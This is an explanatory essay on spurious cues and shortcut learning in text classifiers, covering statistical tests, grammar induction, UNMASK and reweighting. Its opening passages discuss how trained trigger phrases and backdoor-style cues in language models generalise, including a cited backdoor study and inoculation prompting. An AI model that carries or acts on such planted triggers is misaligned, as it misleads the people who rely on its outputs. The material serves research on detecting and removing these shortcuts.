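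In an online discussion of the paper, a reader said the result seemed less strange given how specific the training goals were, since anyone who knew the films would recognise the character. The reply was that a developer usually won't know in advance which parts of a model's background knowledge will matter. In a later film, the character also protects the heroine in 1984, so the opposite response would have been just as reasonable.

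### What the training data left open

The rules that the training examples excluded can explain much of the difference between these results. In the duck experiment, every example had the same phrase in the same instruction, so the examples were consistent with a response triggered by the phrase, by the word "duck" or by the instruction.

A linear example in the style of the earlier ones illustrates this. Let the vector for a prompt's cue be

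$$v=f+d+p$$

where $f$ stands for the instruction, $d$ for "duck" and $p$ for the rest of the phrase. Assume the parts are unrelated, with squared lengths of 4, 3 and 1. Training on this cue alone gives weights proportional to $v$. Now add equally many clean examples with the same instruction but a phrase that doesn't mention ducks, $v'=f+q$, and let the weights be proportional to $v-v'$. The instruction cancels out:

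| Cue in the test prompt | Response without clean examples | Response with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained duck phrase | 8 | 4 |
| New duck phrase | 7 | 3 |
| New phrase without "duck", same instruction | 4 | 0 |

In the first column, the new duck phrase works almost as well as the trained one, but any phrase in the same instruction also works to a lesser extent. Without a test of such phrases, the two columns are hard to tell apart. Clean examples that lack the instruction would not narrow the response in this model. That fits another of Saxena's results, in which adding ordinary harmless examples to the training data for the tags made little difference.

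The fish recipes gave a more useful contrast because the harmless examples were also recipes. They also covered many dishes, so a model could not identify all the poisonous ones from a single name. The instruction to adopt an unexpected character was always worded the same way, so its words predicted the behaviour as well as its meaning did, and an instruction with the opposite meaning still contained most of those words. For the presidents, a model could fit the training data equally well by memorising each number separately or by learning the general rule, which may be why the outcome depended on the random seed.

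*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) reports a response rate of 0.976 to unseen types of cue after training on a broad set and 0.185 after training on a narrow one. This supports the importance of varied training data, but the broad set was also larger, which may explain some of the difference. Variety among the cues isn't the only factor, either. Lelle found that the part of a phrase a classifier responded to depended on the phrase and on the pretrained model.

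Training examples without an unwanted habit can narrow a model's response to a learned cue if their prompts vary. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on answers that combined a wanted habit with an unwanted one, such as writing in French and writing in capitals. They added an instruction to show the unwanted habit, as in ordinary inoculation prompting. For the 5% of examples that showed only the wanted habit, they replaced this instruction with either a single neutral prompt or a range of prompts, some of which forbade the unwanted habit.

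On average over six pairs of habits, the range of prompts was better than the single prompt at preventing the unwanted habit from appearing when nobody asked for it. When the unwanted habit was a poetic style, the single neutral prompt did worse than ordinary inoculation. In their full method, Dymkiewicz and colleagues also repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training data. The improvement then extended to kinds of prompt that were absent from training, so the models had not merely memorised the training prompts. Mislabelled examples of the unwanted habit in the clean set made the habit appear much more often, while clean examples left under the inoculation instruction had little effect.

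## Finding a cue family that nobody has listed

Most remedies for shortcuts start from a cue that someone has already identified. Developers need to know a cue's words to mask it and be able to name it to write an inoculation prompt. The spurious score and SHIFT can reveal an unknown cue, but only one word or one internal feature at a time. A developer with a new dataset could instead test every word for a link with the label, but this can miss a large cue family completely.

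### Fifty phrases too rare to notice

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, measure how far a word's link with a label exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose a word occurs in $n$ texts and a share $\hat p$ of them have the label. If the share would be $p_0$ without any link, the z-statistic is

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

A word stands out if it is frequent and appears mostly under one label. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) gives the example of "nobody" in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. The word occurs in 2,368 training pairs labelled as contradictions and only 13 others. With three equally common labels, its z is about 68.

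Testing many words produces false alarms, so the threshold has to rise with the number of tests. For 20,000 words, a threshold of about 5 keeps the chance of even one false alarm near 1%.

An invented dataset has 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts. It contains a family of 50 phrases. Each phrase occurs in 20 positive and 5 negative texts, and no text contains more than one of them.

| Feature tested | Positive texts | Negative texts | z |
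|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase | 20 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Any phrase in the family | 1,000 | 250 | 21.2 |

Each phrase falls below the threshold, though the family as a whole is far above it. When $k$ phrases are equally common and equally lopsided, each phrase's z is the family's z divided by $\sqrt{k}$. Lowering the threshold to 3 would not help much, because about 54 of 20,000 unrelated words would then pass by chance.

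Natural families are usually uneven, which can be more misleading. If one phrase made up half of the 1,250 occurrences, its z would be 15.0 and the test would find it. A developer might then mask that phrase and consider the problem solved. The other 49 phrases would still have a joint z of 15.0, although their individual z values would average only about 2.

A classifier with pretrained embeddings can still learn the cue. If the 50 phrases have similar embeddings, all 1,250 texts train it to respond to what the phrases have in common.

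### Words that affect predictions

Another approach is to find the words that a trained classifier relies on. Wang and Culotta took the words with the largest weights in a word-counting classifier, which gave 366 words for film reviews. Two people labelled some of these words as spurious or genuine, and a second classifier learned to tell the two groups apart.

Most of its information came from matched sentences. For each sentence $s$ that contains a word $w$, the method removes the word and finds the sentence $s^*$ with the most similar context. It then averages the difference between their labels, which are $1$ or $-1$:

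$$\tau_w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s:\,w\in s}(y_s-y_{s^*})$$

"It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched "it's rare to see a movie that", but their labels were opposite, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. A sentence about Spielberg's direction matched one about the direction of someone called Kevin, and both were positive.

On four datasets, the word classifier ranked a random spurious word above a random genuine one 66% to 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it was trained on one dataset and used on another, the range was 70% to 74%. Removing the words it rated most spurious raised the film-review classifier's score, a ranking measure of the same kind, by up to 20 points on texts where the cue misleads. It lowered the score by about 20 points on texts where the cue helps.

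Matching could work well for a cue family. The closest match for "I saw it in March" may be "I saw it in April", which probably has the same label, so "March" would correctly look spurious. But "March" has to be among the words the method checks, and it might not be, because a word-counting classifier learns a separate weight for each word and the weights of rare words often stay small. Wang and Culotta also found that many of their errors came from rare words, which lacked good matches.

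Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, replaced the labelled words with three automatic steps:

1. Rank words by how much attention BERT gives them when it classifies a text.
2. Compare the ranking with one from another dataset for the same task, and keep words that rank high in only one. "Great" should matter everywhere, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews.
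3. Replace each remaining word with similar words, and drop it from the list if accuracy hardly changes.

Three people judged each word. The table shows how many of the top 50 they considered spurious.

| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Some of the results look like parts of cue families. The Yelp list includes "burgers", "donuts" and "pancakes", and the kitchen list includes brands such as "Pyrex", "Cuisinart" and "Oxo". The method still treats each word separately.

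Step 3 is a serious problem for cue families. It assumes that a shortcut breaks when a similar word replaces the cue, as when "loaf" replaced "bread" and the prediction changed. That is true if the classifier has memorised one word. But if it has learned to respond to months, replacing "March" with "April" doesn't change the prediction, so the method takes "March" for a genuine cue and discards it. The better a shortcut generalises, the more likely it is to pass this check. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this case.

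The ranking also penalises rare words, to exclude those that score high by accident. The method subtracts $\lambda/\log(1+c)$, where $c$ is the word's frequency, from the logarithm of the word's importance. With $\lambda=8$, one of the values they tried, a phrase that occurs 25 times would need almost four times the attention of one that occurs 1,250 times to get the same rank. The penalty therefore also puts a family split into 50 phrases at a disadvantage.

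In a test on biographies of surgeons and physicians, gender was deliberately made a strong cue. Six of the method's top ten words were gendered pronouns or titles, and 9 of the 12 such words in the data were in the top 50. Masking the confirmed words during training reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 to 0.9 points, mainly by lowering accuracy on women from 99.5% to 92.4%.

Attention is only one way to score words, and the choice of method matters. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) describes a test in which researchers added two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", to some film reviews. When both occurred in a review, their order determined the label. A BERT classifier trained on this data classified every modified test review correctly, while one trained on the original reviews did no better than chance on them. The researchers therefore knew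 that a good scoring method should rank these two words highest.

| Scoring method | Share of planted words found |
|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient × input | 0.31 |

Gradient L2, among the simplest of these methods, measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in a word's embedding in any direction. All the methods easily found single-word shortcuts, but results for pairs of words depended on the model and text length. Filippova and Ebert leave more abstract shortcuts to future work.

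This type of score could find a phrase from a cue family in an individual review, because it doesn't depend on how common the phrase is. The developer would still have to notice that high scores for "March" in one review and "November" in another have the same cause.

### Grouping phrases with a grammar

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, group phrases automatically. They fit a probabilistic grammar to a dataset's sentences without using the labels. The grammar consists of symbols and of rules for replacing them with words or other symbols. An illustrative set of rules for mentions of a film's length is

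$$D\to N\;U,\qquad N\to\text{90}\mid\text{five},\qquad U\to\text{minutes}\mid\text{hours}$$

Here $D$ can produce "90 minutes", "five hours" and two other phrases. Each rule has a probability, and the probability of a sentence's structure is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it. Training adjusts these probabilities to make the sentences in the dataset as likely as possible. The grammar has 96 symbols, and people have to work out afterwards what each one means from the phrases it produces.

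The next step finds the most likely structure of every sentence and measures how much each phrase reveals about the label. Friedman and colleagues then group the most informative phrases that come from the same symbol and lean towards the same label. On IMDB film reviews, this produced several recognisable families:

| Group | Examples | Reviews | Share with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
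| Low ratings | "4/10", "3/10" | 429 | 96.8% negative |
| High ratings | "10/10", "8/10" | 486 | 98.8% positive |
| Length | "30 minutes", "2 hours" | 1,412 | 76.7% negative |
| Names, negative | "Steven Seagal", "Uwe Boll" | 174 | 95.5% negative |
| Names, positive | "Walter Matthau", "James Stewart" | 751 | 88.6% positive |

The symbol for ratings also produced "3 out of 10", "my grade: d" and "1/2 from ****". Few people would think to put all of these in a word list.

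However, grouping phrases by the label they lean towards exaggerates their link with it. Suppose 50 phrases have no link with the label and occur in 25 texts each. By chance, about half will lean positive, and on average 58% of the texts containing those phrases will be positive. Together, the phrases in that half will have a z of about 4. The published shares come from the same training reviews that were used to form the groups, so this selection could explain some of the excess.

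The link with film length is too strong for that. The same symbol has a small positive group, 95 reviews with the phrase "many years". Combining both groups removes the selection by label and gives about 1,500 reviews, 74% of them negative, with a z of about 18. It is less clear whether this cue is spurious, since a reviewer who mentions 90 minutes may be complaining that they were wasted.

Another weakness is that the method ranks individual phrases before it groups them, so the 50 phrases in the invented dataset could rank too low to be considered. Adding up the counts for each symbol first would avoid this. Friedman and colleagues also ranked whole rules, which combine many phrases, and found them more abstract but generally less informative about the label.

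To see whether classifiers might use the groups, they compared accuracy on validation texts where a group agrees with the label and texts where it doesn't. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. When both questions mention certain popular topics, such as Donald Trump or New Year, they usually have the same meaning. BERT was right on 98.4% of the pairs that fit this pattern and 56.9% of those that didn't. A similar gap occurred for nearly every group in two datasets, but texts that go against a pattern may be harder for other reasons.

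They therefore also edited sentence pairs. In SNLI, opposite adjectives usually indicate a contradiction. One edit took a pair about two black dogs on a beach and added that the dogs were playing with a white ball, which does not create a contradiction. In 71.1% of such cases, at least one edited version made BERT predict a contradiction. This is good evidence that BERT used the pattern, though the rate would be lower with only one edit per pair.

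Grammars work best for families with a recognisable form, such as ratings or names. "Just after Easter" and "the week the clocks changed" refer to similar times of year, but their forms differ, so a grammar is unlikely to produce them from one symbol. For pairs of sentences, the method also assumes that both have nearly the same structure, and fitting the grammar takes so much computation that the method is limited to short pairs.

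### Balancing every common word at once

A developer might avoid the search altogether by balancing the labels for every common word. Serrano and colleagues did this by giving each training text $i$ a weight $q_i$. For every word $j$ and label $y$, they wanted

$$\frac{\text{total weight of texts with word } j \text{ and label } y}{\text{total weight of texts with word } j}=\frac{1}{\text{number of labels}}$$

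An optimiser searched for text weights that came as close as possible to this for thousands of words at once, covering every word that occurred in at least 100 texts. A text with twice the weight counts twice as much during training. The method reduced the overall imbalance in SNLI, in a dataset of question pairs and in one that pairs questions with sentences, but failed on MNLI, another inference dataset.

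To test the trained models, they took the 50 words most strongly linked to each label. They compared accuracy on texts where such a word appeared with its usual label and texts where it appeared with another, then calculated how likely the difference would be if errors were spread at random. Before reweighting, the probability for RoBERTa was below $10^{-16}$ on two of the three datasets. On the third, where the links between words and labels were weakest, it was between 0.006 and 0.053.

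Reweighting made the models somewhat less biased, but strong evidence of bias remained. The same was true of models without pretraining, so RoBERTa's pretraining cannot fully explain the bias. Reweighting may fall short because it gives the few texts with an unusual label more weight without making them more varied.

Another reason is that balancing single words can strengthen links with pairs of words. Take some invented reviews:

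| Reviews containing | Positive | Negative | Positive after reweighting | Negative after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "box" only | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| "office" only | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| "box office" | 10 | 5 | 105 | 5 |

Giving the ten positive reviews a weight of 10.5 balances both words, since each now has a total weight of 105 in positive reviews and 105 in negative ones. But the positive share for "box office" rises from 67% to 95%. Serrano and colleagues also found that reweighting their data strengthened links between labels and pairs of adjacent words. They conclude that reducing bias in words and longer phrases at the same time is probably impossible, and that changing the data alone won't be enough.

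In principle, balancing single words should work well for some cue families. If no text contains two members and every member is exactly balanced, the family is balanced too, even if nobody knows it exists. In the invented dataset of 50 phrases, each negative text with a phrase would count four times as much as a positive one. But each phrase occurs in only 25 texts, so a minimum of 100 would exclude them all. Lowering the minimum would add many more conditions and make the weights depend on a few texts. The problem of "box office" would also affect families of longer phrases.

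### Patterns written as code

UNMASK, the method of Ravuru and Srivastava, combines several of these ideas. A language model proposes cues, statistical tests check their link with the labels, and edited texts show whether a classifier uses them. Unlike the grammar, UNMASK represents each candidate cue as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. For natural language inference, one candidate returns true if the two sentences share more than two words, and another returns true if the second sentence contains any of 21 negation words.

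For MNLI, GPT-4o was given batches of 40 examples from a sample of 5,000, without their labels, and proposed up to five patterns per batch. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each pattern's code matched its description. Removing faulty and duplicate patterns left 172 of the 625.

The statistical test compares how often a label occurs with and without the pattern. The odds ratio must be at least 1.5, and the result must remain significant after a correction for the number of tests. It must also be significant on the 30% of examples held out to guard against the selection effect that inflated the grammar's groups. Further filters exclude patterns that are almost universal for a label, predict it poorly or overlap with better ones. The ten highest-scoring patterns go on to the next stage.

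To produce the edited texts, GPT-4o removes a pattern, the pattern's code confirms the removal, and Qwen judges the label without seeing the original label. A classifier counts as using the pattern if removing the pattern significantly lowers the probability of the associated label, by more than 3 points on average. Humans checked 100 accepted edited texts and found that 94 had kept their label.

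A large overlap in words had the biggest effect of the nine patterns that BERT used, and removing it lowered the probability of entailment by about 15 points. The three patterns that RoBERTa did not use were all combinations of words associated with contradiction, such as "and" in the first sentence and "never" in the second.

The models may well use the "always" against "never" pattern, even though it failed the test on both of them. Its average effect was 7.4 points, larger than for two of the patterns that passed. But only 27 distinct examples remained for the test, compared with 421 for negation words. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of this size had only a 34% chance of detecting the effect.

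Individual effects are also uncertain because GPT-4o tries to remove all the patterns in a text together, so each figure can include the effects of other patterns. On CivilComments, the collection of online comments, all ten patterns passed this joint test with BERT. When a stricter version removed one pattern at a time, interjections no longer passed.

The edits also can't show whether a cue is spurious. The strongest "spurious" pattern on CivilComments was a list of insults such as "idiot". Removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by 67 points, but insults are clearly relevant to whether a comment is toxic.

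### Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

The patterns can also help remove a shortcut. In 2023, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of the fine-tuned model on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. The idea is that the model's embeddings often contain the information it needs, and the last layer just gives the cue too much weight.

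This requires groups of texts with and without the cue for every label. People normally have to mark the cue by hand, but UNMASK marks it by running its patterns on the training data. With two labels, each pattern splits the data into four groups, and UNMASK takes the same number of texts from each. It then fits the new last layer on the texts selected for all patterns together.

CivilComments is a common test because annotators have marked which of eight identities, such as "Muslim" or "female", each comment mentions. Each identity has a toxic and a harmless group, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these 16 groups. The table shows the results for BERT with different ways of finding the groups.

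| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Ten words most associated with the labels | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Associated words that passed the statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Patterns from a language model, untested | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

RoBERTa improved from 55.7% to 72.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% for BERT with hand-marked groups, so the automatic patterns did at least as well as hand-marking here.

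The ten associated words were all insults, while six of the patterns contained names of groups and together covered six of the eight identities. Each pattern is a small cue family, since it combines several words such as "black" and "white" in a single test. This probably explains much of the patterns' advantage over single words. However, the associated words did better with a product of experts, which trains the classifier alongside a simple model that uses only the patterns. They reached 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for UNMASK.

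Retraining the last layer for natural language inference lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 62.1% to 37.9%, with groups based on negation. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the shortcuts are spread over three labels in a way that a new last layer can't correct.

A weighted product of experts did better. It was tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but often doesn't follow from it. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, where guessing would give 50%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points. BERT's accuracy after the correction varied a good deal across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

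### Can code describe an open-ended family?

UNMASK avoids the problem of the 50 rare phrases if the language model identifies what the phrases have in common. In the invented dataset, a batch of 40 texts would contain five phrases from the family on average, although any particular phrase would appear in only one batch in ten. GPT-4o might detect five mentions of months and write a pattern that lists all twelve, and the statistical test would then apply to the whole family.

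There is some evidence that this happens. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first stages on RewardBench 2, which contains preferred and rejected answers from language models. One pattern was a list of the Harry Potter house names, which were more common in preferred answers. A search for single words could easily have missed this category cue.

A list of phrases can't fully cover a cue family defined by meaning, because there is no limit to the phrasings that belong to it. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method cannot express topics, style or other cues that depend on meaning. They instruct GPT-4o to use exact words, counts or thresholds, and to avoid conditions that require understanding the text.

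One of their own examples shows how a rewrite can pass the check while still containing a negation. The original sentence claims that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may have the form of a pagoda, because "no one knows" how to build them. The rewrite uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead, and it counts as free of negation because the list of 21 words includes "can't" but not "cannot". GPT-4o's instructions forbid such substitutions, but the code can't detect them. If BERT reacts to "cannot" as it does to "can't", these rewrites make its reliance on negation look weaker than it is.

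An incomplete list matters less for finding a family than for removing it. Suppose a pattern covers half of the 1,250 occurrences in the invented dataset. Its z is still 15.0, far above the threshold. Deep Feature Reweighting would then take 125 texts from each of four groups, and the phrases missing from the list would end up in the groups that supposedly lack the cue:

| Texts in the balanced selection | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
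|---|---|---|---|
| With a listed phrase | 125 | 125 | 50% |
| With an unlisted phrase (expected number) | 13.9 | 3.2 | 81% |
| With any phrase from the family | 138.9 | 128.2 | 52% |

The family as a whole is almost balanced, but the unlisted phrases are as unbalanced as before. If the embeddings represent all the phrases in much the same way, the balanced examples will also reduce the new last layer's reliance on the unlisted ones. If each phrase has its own representation, the layer will still rely on the unlisted phrases. A shortcut that generalises well might therefore be easier to remove with an incomplete list than one that consists of memorised phrases. This is an inference that the experiments with UNMASK don't test, because they don't separate listed from unlisted phrases.

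A language model could replace the code and label each text by whether it mentions the time of year, in any wording, much as ChatGPT labelled concepts in reviews. Even with many errors, these labels could reveal a family that exact word counts miss. Suppose a model correctly marks 90% of the texts that contain a phrase from the invented family but wrongly marks 10% of the others. It would mark 2,000 texts, 1,300 of them positive, which gives a z of 13.4.

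Ravuru and Srivastava preferred code because it is cheap and always gives the same answer. Qwen, one of the language models they compared with code, agreed with it in 93.9% of cases on simple surface patterns, but in only 84.8% on patterns that combined several conditions. Code can't supply the correct answers for a family defined by meaning, so people would have to check a sample of the model's answers and make sure that its mistakes don't depend on the review's label. If the model detected times of year more readily in enthusiastic reviews, it could create a link between times of year and positive labels that the texts don't contain.
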